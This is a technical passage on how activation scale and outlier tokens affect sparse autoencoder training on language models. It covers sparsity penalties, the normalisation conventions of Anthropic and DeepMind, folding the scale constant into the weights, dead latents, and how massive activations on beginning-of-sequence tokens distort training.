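**Learning rate.** Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so making the loss $C^2$ times larger hardly changes its steps. But the best biases are $C$ times larger, and steps of the same size take longer to reach them. Gao and colleagues therefore say that the learning rate of the bias they subtract before encoding should in theory grow in proportion to the norm of the data. In practice, they found that an extremely wide range of values worked with little effect on quality, so the learning rate is probably the least worrying item here. Gradient clipping needs more care. In its January 2025 description of its SAE training, Anthropic caps the gradient norm at 1. Gradients for the weight matrices grow with $C^2$, so the cap would apply far more often on long raw activations.

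Biases and thresholds are on the same scale as the inputs, so a fixed starting value can be large at one layer and negligible at another. Bloom started the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations (the point with the smallest total distance to them). Anthropic uses a sample of the data to set each encoder bias so that about 10,000 latents activate on each input at first. Because both methods take the starting value from the data, they adjust automatically to longer inputs.

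In a JumpReLU SAE, the bandwidth, ε, is the width of the window around each threshold within which encoder outputs contribute to the approximate gradient. Lieberum and colleagues found that a wide window gives steady but biased gradients, while one that is too narrow gives gradients so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE never becomes sparse. They set both ε and the initial thresholds to 0.001 for activations with a mean squared norm of 1. If the activations were 400 times longer, the same window would be 400 times narrower relative to the encoder outputs, and far fewer outputs would fall inside it.

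Published values can therefore look very different. Anthropic uses ε = 2, which is 2,000 times Lieberum and colleagues' 0.001, but its activations have a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$. In a model with $n$ = 4,096, that norm is 64, so Anthropic's window is about 3% of the typical norm and Lieberum and colleagues' is about 0.1%. The change of units accounts for a factor of 64 and leaves a factor of about 31. The two setups also use the window differently, since Anthropic lets the approximate gradient train all the parameters, not only the thresholds. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, sets both the initial threshold and the bandwidth to 1.0 after tuning them for that data. Synthetic data differ from a model's activations in more than norm, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of scale, but it is a good reason to check the 0.001 before copying it.

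**The constant inside a tanh penalty.** Anthropic's setup replaces the L1 penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh(c\, m_i), \qquad c = 4$$

where $m_i$ is the feature magnitude. The tanh function rises almost in proportion to its input near zero and then levels off at 1. The penalty therefore acts like L1 on small magnitudes and like a count on large ones, with the changeover around $1/c$ = 0.25. A feature of magnitude 0.05 costs about 0.20λ. At a layer with activations 4.9 times longer, a feature of the same relative size has magnitude 0.245 and costs about 0.75λ. Anyone who moves this penalty from rescaled to raw activations has to change two settings, multiplying λ by $C^2$ and dividing $c$ by $C$.

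The same setup also has a small penalty on latents that stay below their thresholds, to keep them from becoming permanently inactive. This penalty is proportional to a length, so its coefficient needs a factor of $C$, as with L1.

### Correcting the loss instead of the inputs

Most practitioners currently rescale the activations before training, but one can also leave them raw and put the correction into the loss. *FineScope* (2025), which uses SAEs to select training data for specialised language models, minimises an FVU-based error instead of the plain squared error. The stated aim is to make errors comparable across layers and the weights on the other loss terms more transferable.

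Whether this works depends on the penalty. Dividing the squared error by the variance removes its factor of $C^2$. An L0 penalty has no factor of $C$ either, so the correction is exact. An L1 penalty still grows with $C$, and the loss becomes

$$\mathrm{FVU} + \lambda C \sum_i g_i$$

This overcorrects. With activations 4.9 times longer, a shared λ would now penalize the deeper layer 4.9 times more strongly instead of 4.9 times more weakly. For an ordinary L1 penalty with unit-norm columns, the correct adjustment multiplies λ by the layer's norm, not by its square.

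Fengyuan Hu (2024), in *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, did multiply by the square, because standard SAEs trained on every layer of GPT-2 had shown a tenfold difference in L1 loss between two layers of the same run. L0 also varied, near 100 at some layers and near 10 at others. Hu trained these SAEs on MLP outputs, not the residual stream, but the arithmetic is the same for any vectors.

Hu argued that the L1 penalty grows roughly in proportion to the norm of the reconstruction, while the squared error grows with the square of the norm. Hu assumed a sparse code, nearly orthogonal decoder columns, and a fixed cosine similarity between input and reconstruction. The derivation at the start of this section gives the same result without those assumptions.

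The proposed remedy changes both the encoder and the loss:

$$c(x) = \tanh\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}} + \epsilon)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\, \bar{r}^{\,2} \sum_i c_i(x)$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean norm of the layer's inputs, α is a coefficient shared by all layers, and ε is Gaussian noise (unrelated to the JumpReLU bandwidth). The decoder columns can have any length.

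The tanh keeps every activation between 0 and 1, however long the input vector is. If a layer's vectors double in length, the decoder columns can double in length while the activations stay the same. The squared error then quadruples and the sum of activations doesn't change, so the penalty coefficient has to quadruple, the square of the change in norm, to keep the same balance between the two terms. In a standard SAE with unit-norm columns, the activations would double, so doubling the coefficient would be enough.

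The noise keeps the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations and growing its free columns. It badly disturbs activations near 0, where tanh is steep, and hardly affects those near 1, where tanh is flat. The SAE does best with activations that are either 0 or close to 1, so Hu's L1 penalty, which sums them, comes close to a count of active latents and scales like L0.

Hu compared two runs of this design with two runs of the standard one, each on 100 million activations. In the standard runs, layers with larger mean norms tended to have a higher L0, though the linear fit was poor. The normalised runs showed no statistically significant positive relationship. Their reconstructions were also nearly as long as the inputs, which suggests much less shrinkage. However, they converged more slowly and ended with slightly higher reconstruction losses.

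Removing the effect of length evidently doesn't make layers equally sparse. In the normalised runs, L0 rose with depth and then fell, which Hu tentatively attributed to activations being more "discrete" near the model's input and output. Bloom's residual-stream SAEs also used fewer latents at the last two layers than at layer 9.

The most criticised claim was that normalisation reduced performance only slightly. Hu had replaced GPT-2's activations with each SAE's reconstructions, measured how well the model still predicted text, and found no visible difference between the two designs. A commenter objected that the comparison was unfair unless the SAEs had similar L0, because an SAE that uses more latents usually reconstructs better. Hu replied that the mean L0 values were within a factor of two. The commenter answered that in their experience a factor of two makes a "pretty huge difference",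 and that Hu should compare whole tradeoff curves or a pair of SAEs with almost identical L0. Hu pointed to an added comparison at layer 5, where the L0 values nearly matched and the scores again did not visibly differ.

That answers the objection for one layer. The four runs also used different learning rates and sparsity coefficients, and the new design changed the activation function, the noise and the decoder constraint along with the scaling of the penalty. The scaling argument predicts the weaker link between norm and L0, but the experiment can't separate the effect of scaling the penalty from the effects of the other changes.

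## Dividing a layer's activations by one constant

Most SAE training code puts every layer's activations on a common scale before training, so that one sparsity coefficient λ has a chance of working at all of them. Per-layer rescaling does this with a single number per layer. If $x_{\mathrm{raw}}$ is an activation as the model computes it, the SAE trains on

$$x = \frac{x_{\mathrm{raw}}}{C}$$

where the scale constant $C$ is the same for every token at that layer. Practitioners usually estimate $C$ once from a sample of tokens and then keep it fixed. The sample needn't be large. If the norms have a coefficient of variation (CV) of 50%, an average over 10,000 tokens is typically off by about 0.5%, although a few outlier tokens can distort it far more.

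### Two conventions

In April 2024, Anthropic scaled its data so that the mean norm was $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates, and Anthropic still did so in January 2025. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead made the mean squared norm equal to 1, and McDougall and colleagues kept that choice for Gemma 3. Applied to two layers of Gemma 2 27B, which has 4,608 coordinates, the conventions give:

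| | Anthropic | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Target | mean norm = √n | mean squared norm = 1 |
| Formula for C | mean raw norm ÷ √n | RMS raw norm |
| C at layer 12 | 49 | 3,300 |
| C at layer 31 | 286 | 19,400 |
| Typical norm after rescaling | 68 | 1 |

The constants come from Hollowell's mean norms, without adjusting for the difference between mean and RMS norm. Under either convention, layer 31's constant is 5.9 times layer 12's, so dividing by the constants gives the two layers the same typical norm.

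Anthropic wanted a given λ to mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes, whereas Lieberum and colleagues wanted λ and the JumpReLU bandwidth ε to transfer between the layers and sites of one model.

For the residual stream of a single model, the choice hardly matters, because $n$ is the same at every layer. Across model sizes, however, the conventions disagree about what "the same λ" is. Suppose a rescaled activation is a sum of $k$ perpendicular features, each of size $a$. With Anthropic's target,

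$$k a^2 = n, \qquad a = \sqrt{n/k}$$

An L1 penalty removes a fraction $\lambda/(2a)$ of each feature's activation $a$. Under Anthropic's $\sqrt{n}$ convention, if a model with four times as many coordinates also has four times as many active features per token, $a$ stays the same and so does the fraction lost, so the convention is right for this case. If the wider model has no more active features than the narrow one, $a$ doubles and the same $\lambda$ has half the effect. DeepMind's target gives $a = 1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of active features per token, which keeps the effect constant in the second case but not the first. Real models may well fall between these cases. Anthropic states its goal but gives no argument for $\sqrt{n}$.

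There is better evidence that the bandwidth transfers. Lieberum and colleagues tried different bandwidths at several layers and sites, found that 0.001 worked well, and used it for every SAE in the release. They trained SAEs at several sparsity levels at each site, more than 2,000 in all, so they didn't rely on λ transferring perfectly.

A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so there are two sets of activations to rescale. Lieberum and colleagues divided both by $\sqrt{n}$. The inputs have exactly this norm because they come straight from an RMSNorm whose gains the researchers had moved into the next weight matrix, but the outputs' typical norm can still vary between layers. Since the error is measured on the outputs, a shared λ can be too strong at one layer and too weak at another.

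### Converting λ between the conventions

Activations on Anthropic's scale are about $\sqrt{n}$ times longer than on DeepMind's. Since λ has to grow with length under L1 and with its square under L0, the conversions are

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{Anthropic}} = \sqrt{n}\;\lambda_{\mathrm{DeepMind}} \ \text{(L1)}, \qquad \lambda_{\mathrm{Anthropic}} = n\,\lambda_{\mathrm{DeepMind}} \ \text{(L0)}$$

Lieberum and colleagues trained one group of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 coefficient of 6×10⁻⁴, which gave about 50 active latents per token. This model has $n$ = 3,584, so the coefficient would be 3,584 × 0.0006 ≈ 2.15 on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic's default L1 coefficient of 5 would be 5/√3,584 ≈ 0.084 on DeepMind's scale.

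These formulas are exact only if every token has the same norm, because one convention fixes the mean norm and the other fixes the RMS norm. Otherwise the L0 factor is $n(1 + \mathrm{CV}^2)$, and the L1 factor is its square root. With the CV of 21% that Aparin and Gaintseva measured on Gemma 2 9B's own output, the converted coefficient would be 2.25 instead of 2.15. With the 53% they measured for the last prompt token, it would be 2.75.

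Anthropic's newer tanh penalty has no exact counterpart in Gemma Scope. Converting it to DeepMind's scale means dividing λ by $n$ and multiplying the constant inside the tanh by $\sqrt{n}$, from 4 to about 239 for Gemma 2 9B. For large magnitudes, the converted penalty is close enough to a count of active features for a rough comparison. Anthropic suggests λ between about 10 and 20, which is five to nine times the 2.15 above. Anthropic's SAEs aren't necessarily sparser, though, because the penalty's gradient also reaches different parameters in the two setups.

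### Folding the constant into the SAE

An SAE trained this way expects rescaled inputs, which is a nuisance for anyone who wants to attach it to a model. Folding rewrites the SAE's parameters so that it accepts raw activations and returns raw reconstructions. The derivation here follows an appendix by Lieberum and colleagues, whose SAEs also subtract the decoder bias before encoding. Starting from a raw activation, the SAE as trained computes

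$$f = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}\!\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\left(\frac{x_{\mathrm{raw}}}{C} - b_{\mathrm{dec}}\right) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x}_{\mathrm{raw}} = C\,(W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}})$$

Begin by taking the factor 1/C outside everything in the encoder:

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x_{\mathrm{raw}} + b'_{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad b'_{\mathrm{enc}} = C\, b_{\mathrm{enc}} - C\, W_{\mathrm{enc}} b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

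The new encoder bias now includes the subtraction of the decoder bias. Next, move 1/C through the JumpReLU. Shrinking its input by $C$ has the same effect as raising its threshold by $C$ and shrinking its output:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z/C) = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta'}(z), \qquad \theta' = C\,\theta$$

Finally, the $C$ in front of the decoder cancels the 1/C that came out of the JumpReLU. Only the decoder bias still needs it:

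$$f' = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta'}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x_{\mathrm{raw}} + b'_{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x}_{\mathrm{raw}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f' + b'_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad b'_{\mathrm{dec}} = C\, b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Both weight matrices stay the same, but the activations are multiplied by $C$, so $f' = C f$. This change is easy to miss because Lieberum and colleagues write $f$ for both versions.

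For example, take a layer with $C$ = 200 and a latent with encoder bias −1 and threshold 0.5. Suppose the dot product of the latent's encoder row with a raw activation is 1,000, and with the decoder bias is 0.5. As trained, the latent's encoder output is 1,000/200 − 0.5 − 1 = 3.5, which is above the threshold, so the latent's activation is 3.5. After folding, the encoder bias is 200 × (−1 − 0.5) = −300 and the threshold is 200 × 0.5 = 100. The encoder output is 1,000 − 300 = 700, which is again above the threshold, so the latent's activation is 700, or 200 × 3.5.

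The same steps, minus the one for the threshold, work for ReLU and TopK encoders. They fail for an encoder that ends in a tanh, such as Hu's, because scaling a tanh's input doesn't scale its output by the same factor. One can instead divide the encoder matrix by $C$ and multiply the decoder matrix by $C$, which keeps the activations at their training values and makes the decoder columns $C$ times longer. Either way, a feature's magnitude is $C$ times its value in training and is a length in the model's own units.

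Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, standardise activations with the mean and standard deviation of an initial buffer, and fold both into the SAE's weights after training. They then rescale the decoder columns back to unit norm and adjust the encoder to match, so that the SAE's outputs don't change.

Anthropic's notes describe the conversion to unit-norm columns but don't mention folding the scale constant, which affects how to read their results. Anthropic lists a residual-stream SAE whose activations sum to 19.1 per token over 33.2 active latents, about 0.58 each, and warns that such totals depend on its normalisation. On DeepMind's scale, the equivalent SAE would have activations about $\sqrt{n}$ times smaller, with the same L0 and relative error.

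An SAE with $C$ folded in carries a scale measured on one dataset. Lieberum and colleagues tested whether this causes problems when the SAE is used on a different model. They used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to reconstruct activations from the instruction-tuned version as it answered 1,024 prompts. They tested these activations both as they were and rescaled to have the same expected norm as the base model's activations.

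Rescaling lowered the L0 of individual SAEs but made the tradeoff between L0 and FVU very slightly worse. The drop in L0 suggests that the chat activations had larger norms, since scaling inputs down brings fewer latents over fixed thresholds. Lieberum and colleagues found no evidence of a benefit and noted that SAEs adapt surprisingly well to different values of L0. This suggests that modest mismatches in $C$ do little harm, but it is weak evidence about omitting the constant, which can put the inputs off by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

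### Rescaling options in SAE libraries

Most SAE libraries follow Anthropic's convention, under different names. In SAELens, a widely used open-source library, the option is `normalize_activations="expected_average_only_in"`. The library's guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, recommends it for matching Anthropic's setup, and its main example combines the option with Anthropic's default L1 coefficient of 5. A shorter L1 example uses the same coefficient but omits the option, so it's worth checking that rescaling is on when copying that example.

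For DeepMind's L0 loss, the guide uses Anthropic's scale with a bandwidth of 0.01, for activations with 1,024 coordinates. On that scale, DeepMind's bandwidth of 0.001 would become 0.001 × √1,024 = 0.032, about three times the guide's value. The guide advises trying a larger bandwidth if L0 doesn't fall during training, and the change of scale may be partly why this helps. The initial threshold may also cause confusion, because SAELens starts the threshold itself at 0.1, while Anthropic trains the logarithm of each threshold and starts that logarithm at 0.1, which taken literally means a threshold of about 1.1.

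Some SAELens settings assume no particular scale. Its matching pursuit SAEs, for example, add one latent at a time until the length of the remaining error falls below an absolute threshold. The guide warns that some models and layers may need a threshold as high as 10 or even 50.

Another open-source library, maintained by OpenMOSS, calls this setting `norm_activation`. According to OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models*, the target is again an average norm of $\sqrt{n}$. The default in OpenMOSS's reference documentation is "dataset-wise", which is per-layer rescaling. The "batch-wise" option presumably recalculates the constant for each batch. With 4,096 tokens per batch and a CV of 50%, the constant would fluctuate by a little under 1%, which should be harmless. The "token-wise" option instead divides each token's activation by its own norm.

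The saev library, which trains SAEs on vision models, has separate settings for centring and scaling. According to OSU NLP Group's *Module saev.data.config*, `scale_mean` subtracts an approximate dataset mean and `scale_norm` scales the activations to an average norm of $\sqrt{n}$. Both are on by default, and the library estimates the means from about 524,000 random samples.

Rescaling is optional for TopK SAEs, which have no λ. The model card *olmo 3 7b think saes* lists TopK SAEs at layers 7, 15, 23 and 31 that reconstruct raw activations. It also lists versions that use SAELens's `layer_norm` option, which normalises each token at runtime. This normalisation can't be folded into fixed weights because the divisor changes from token to token.

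The SAELens guide doesn't cover folding, so a saved SAE is worth testing before use. One can run it on raw activations and again on activations divided by $C$, then compare the FVU and L0 from each run with the values from training. At the wrong scale, they will usually differ noticeably from the training values.

### Mean offsets and dead latents

Dividing a layer's activations by $C$ doesn't change any vector's direction or the ratio between any two vectors' lengths, so an activation vector that was 300 times longer than its neighbours is still 300 times longer. It also scales the mean activation and the spread around it by the same factor, so it can't help when the mean is too large compared with the spread. In that case, many latents can be dead, meaning they never activate on any input.

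Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the problem with the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where μ is the mean activation vector and σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. Before training, a latent has a random encoder row $w$ and no bias, so its encoder output is

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

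The term $w \cdot \mu$ is the same for every token. When γ is large, this constant is much larger than the part that depends on the input. A latent whose row points away from the mean then gets a negative value on every token and never activates, while one whose row points strongly along the mean activates on every token.

Assuming roughly normal distributions, Simon and colleagues calculate how many latents are dead at the start. Out of 100,000 test tokens, the most extreme one should lie about 4.26 standard deviations out. A ReLU latent is dead if even that token can't lift its output above zero, which happens with probability $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A TopK latent must also rank among the $k$ largest at least once, so its probability is higher, about $\Phi(t_k - 4.26/\gamma)$. Here $t_k$ depends on the fraction of latents that can be active,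 and equals 2.42 when $k$ is 64 out of 8,192. The formulas give:

| γ | Dead at the start, ReLU | Dead at the start, TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

Replacing μ and σ with μ/C and σ/C leaves γ as it was, so neither Anthropic's constant nor DeepMind's changes these percentages.

The predictions hold up fairly well on real activations. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of ReLU deaths and 0.89 with the share of TopK deaths. (They measured γ after normalising each token, so that variation in token length wouldn't hide the offset.)

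Centring fixes this by subtracting the mean, which removes $w \cdot \mu$. If the SAE subtracts its decoder bias before encoding, the data can be centred by starting that bias at the centre of the data. At the start of training, this cut dead latents from 83% to almost none on the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, which predicts molecular structures. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents also captured more known biological concepts than an uncentred one with 8,192 (100 compared with 73).

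Centring usually helps less when training SAEs on language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, and centring made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia. The choice of centre mattered for ModernBERT, a text encoder. At its layer 16, 55% of latents were dead at the start without centring. Subtracting the ordinary mean raised this to 89%, because a few tokens with very large norms had pulled the mean away from the typical activation. Using the geometric median, as Bloom had for GPT-2 small in 2024, reduced it to zero. Simon and colleagues point out that Anthropic's method of setting each encoder bias from a sample of data also accounts for the mean implicitly.

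Rescaling may still speed up recovery during training. Dead latents of the ReLU kind can revive only as the bias learns the mean, and the bias has further to move when the mean is large in absolute terms. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both had γ of about 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead, but the mean's length was about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, AlphaFold3 still had 98% dead latents, while ESM3 had 83%. The models differ in many other ways, but experiments on synthetic data with γ fixed at 20 showed the same slowdown. Recovery can still be slow at a smaller scale. With a mean of length 10, the bias had covered only about 60% of the distance to it after a million steps, in a run where every parameter received updates of equal size.

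Centring failed on the main test layer of one model, the genomic model Evo1. After centring, 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training, because 4 of the 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance. Latents that weren't aligned with those directions almost never entered the top $k$. PCA whitening, which rescales each principal component to equal variance, removed these deaths too.

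## Beginning-of-sequence and other outlier tokens

Per-layer rescaling leaves an outlier token just as extreme relative to the other tokens in its layer. In many language models, the largest outlier is the first token of each sequence, which is often a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein measured peaks of 310 times the usual norm in Llama-3.1-8B and 11 times in Gemma-3-12B, both due to the first token.

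### Why the first token's vector is unusual

In these models a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reduces attention at the first position to the same linear map for every text. If the first token is always BOS, the input is also the same, so its residual vector at a given layer is identical in every text.

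The vector is nearly constant even when the first token is an ordinary word. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every vocabulary item as the first token in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, at least 98% of the items developed extreme values in that position, but rarely did later in a sequence.

A few coordinates account for almost all of the extra length. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a coordinate's value a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token has massive activations, always in the same two coordinates. Their magnitudes at one layer were 1,264 and 781, against a median of 0.4. Together they give the vector a norm of

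$$\sqrt{1264^2 + 781^2} \approx 1{,}486$$

An ordinary token's activation vector in this model has 5,120 coordinates. If they are roughly normally distributed with the same median magnitude, the vector's norm is about 42. A coordinate about 3,000 times the median therefore makes the vector only about 35 times longer than usual. Papers on massive activations often report the ratio between coordinates, but the ratio between norms matters for an SAE's loss.

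The values hardly vary between texts. Over 100 sequences, the larger one in LLaMA2-13B had an average magnitude of 1,277.5 and a standard deviation of 14.6. The model also depends on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set both to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average values left it at 4.88, so they seem to work as fixed biases.

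Many attention heads use the first token as an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is useful, and these heads put most of the weight on the first token. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), that token's keys and values have unusually small norms. Attending to it therefore adds little to the residual stream.

Normalisation makes the sink easy for an attention head to detect. With all gains at 1, RMSNorm would divide the LLaMA2-13B vector by about 21, leaving the two large coordinates at about 61 and 38 and a typical other coordinate at 0.02. The next sublayer receives almost the same vector whatever the original token was.

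Attention sinks don't require a large norm, however. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and changed only the normalisation. Adding an RMSNorm to each sublayer's output cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of attention sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. The norm therefore has to be measured directly, even when an attention map shows a sink. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise sublayer outputs, which may help explain why Gemma-3-12B's ratio is so much lower than Llama's.

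### Affected layers and tokens

The excess usually appears within one or two early layers and vanishes near the end. This table converts Sun, Canziani and colleagues' results, which count attention and MLP sublayers separately, into whole layers numbered from 1:

| Model | Number of layers | Excess appears | Later layers cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 |
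| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

An early MLP adds the extreme values, the residual sum carries them forward, and late layers add nearly opposite values. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's activations in Qwen3-4B grew several hundredfold at a single layer and its norm then stayed stable through the middle layers. The trigger may be a single coordinate of the early MLP's input. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the extreme values appear once that coordinate passes a certain level.

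In Llama 3 8B, the BOS token's excess norm comes from the first layer. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the contribution of that layer's MLP at the BOS position in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. The BOS norm, normally about 100 times that of other tokens, then stayed within twice theirs.

Since the outlier's norm stays nearly constant through the middle layers while ordinary norms grow, the ratio of the outlier's norm to ordinary norms tends to fall with depth. If ordinary norms grew 4.9-fold, as in GPT2-XL, an outlier that began at 50 times the ordinary norm would end up at about 10 times.

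The first token isn't always the only outlier. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in different places in different models:

- GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B have them only on the first token.
- LLaMA2-7B also has them on the first full stop or newline.
- Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-70B have them on the first token, on delimiters such as commas, and on some words with little meaning, such as "of" and "and".

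Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the delimiter outliers to the same mechanism as the first-token outlier. In early layers, several heads make a delimiter attend mostly to itself, so it is nearly as isolated from the rest of the text as the first token.

In some models the outlier depends on BOS itself. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B only when the input began with BOS. In Gemma 3 they persisted without BOS but were much smaller. Omitting BOS from the input is a poor fix because it made all the Gemma models worse at predicting text.

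Chat formatting can also produce outliers. Lieberum and colleagues note that in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the tokens that open the user's turn have much larger norms than other tokens.

### One outlier among 1,024 tokens

Suppose each sequence has 1,024 tokens, of which 1,023 have norm 1 and the first has norm 50. The total squared norm is 1,023 + 2,500 = 3,523, and the outlier supplies 71% of it. The two averages react very differently:

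$$\text{mean norm} = \frac{1023 + 50}{1024} \approx 1.05, \qquad \text{RMS norm} = \sqrt{\frac{3523}{1024}} \approx 1.85$$

Squared error also weights the outlier heavily. An error of 1% of the outlier's length adds 0.25 to the loss, as much as an error of half an ordinary token's length. Early training therefore strongly favors fitting the outlier first. Since the outlier is nearly constant, a single latent could reconstruct most of it, after which the outlier would add little to the loss.

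The outlier would still distort the FVU. Suppose the SAE reconstructs the outlier perfectly and leaves a squared error of 0.2 on every ordinary token. If the mean activation is close to zero, the FVU is about 0.2 on ordinary tokens alone but only 0.06 on all tokens.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found much larger distortions in real models. In the middle layers of ten models, the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Their SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction.

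The outlier also inflates the scale constant $C$, which is based on the mean norm in Anthropic's convention and the RMS norm in DeepMind's. This makes the sparsity penalty on ordinary tokens too strong, by the same factor as $C$ under L1 and by the square of that factor under L0. The table shows how much a single outlier in 1,024 tokens multiplies each quantity. The norms of 11 and 310 are the peaks for Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B.

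| Outlier's norm | Share of squared norm | C, Anthropic | C, DeepMind | Effective L0 penalty, Anthropic | Effective L0 penalty, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11% | × 1.01 | × 1.06 | × 1.02 | × 1.12 |
| 50 | 71% | × 1.05 | × 1.85 | × 1.10 | × 3.44 |
| 310 | 99% | × 1.30 | × 9.74 | × 1.69 | × 95 |

Anthropic's convention is much more robust to the outlier because it doesn't square the norms. With DeepMind's, the same λ would penalize ordinary tokens more at layers with the outlier than at layers without it. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the outlier is absent after layer 1 and present after layer 2. If its norm were 50 times that of an ordinary token, the effective L0 penalty on ordinary tokens would increase by a factor of 3.4 between these layers, even if those tokens hadn't changed. The penalty would then weaken as this ratio fell with depth.

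Sequence length matters too, because each sequence has only one first token, whose effect is diluted in longer sequences. In sequences of 128 tokens, the outlier of norm 50 would supply 95% of the squared norm and multiply DeepMind's $C$ by 4.5. Delisle and Tan saw the same kind of dilution when they evaluated a public SAE for Pythia-160M. The first principal component held 88% of the variance in 128-token sequences, 67% in 512-token sequences, and 33% in 2,049-token contexts made by joining several texts. A constant measured on short prompts with their first tokens included may therefore be badly wrong for long documents.

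Folding an inflated $C$ into the SAE still returns feature magnitudes to the model's units. But it doesn't reverse the effects of the stronger penalty, which may have removed weak features from ordinary tokens or, under L1, shrunk the ones that remain.

### Leaving outliers out

The simplest remedy is to leave outlier tokens out of training. Lieberum and colleagues did not collect activations from BOS tokens, end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens or padding (filler that brings short texts up to a common length), and they also excluded these tokens from their evaluation results.

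The SAEs on the instruction-tuned model were trained on ordinary documents put into Gemma's chat format. The tokens that open the user's turn, which have very large norms and are the same in every document, were dropped, but the tokens that open the model's reply were kept.

Excluding the first token's activation vector from SAE training loses little when that vector is identical in every text, since it then carries no information about the text. But the exclusion causes a problem when someone splices the SAE into the model, so that the later layers run on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The model relies on the first token's extreme values, which the SAE has never learned to reproduce.

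Delisle and Tan measured this effect with TopK SAEs that use up to 64 latents per token. They trained one version on all tokens and another without activations with norms more than ten times the median. "Loss" in the table is the model's next-token prediction loss with the SAE spliced in at every position, so lower is better.

| Model | FVU on ordinary tokens, trained on all | FVU on ordinary tokens, trained without outliers | Loss, trained on all | Loss, trained without outliers |
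|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0944 | 0.0930 | 4.11 | 5.32 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1287 | 0.1282 | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.1739 | 0.1716 | 3.04 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0135 | 0.0167 | 2.50 | 2.87 |

The SAEs trained without outliers did much worse when applied to every position, with an FVU of 3.5 for GPT-2 and 6.4 for Gemma 2 2B, far worse than always predicting the mean. Anyone who splices in such an SAE should therefore keep the original activations at the excluded positions. Results obtained this way don't measure how well the SAE performs at those positions.

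Excluding the outliers lowered the FVU on ordinary tokens by at most about 1.5%, and raised it by 23% in Qwen2.5 7B. But the experiment used TopK SAEs, which have no λ, so it can't measure how much exclusion helps an L1 or JumpReLU SAE whose penalty depends on $C$. For those SAEs, another option is to keep the outliers in the training data but estimate $C$ from ordinary tokens only.

### Finding outliers by their norm

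Dropping the first position removes the outlier tokens only if they occur there. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the first principal component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen2.5 7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Filtering out a list of special tokens can also miss outliers such as full stops and common words, which aren't on the list.

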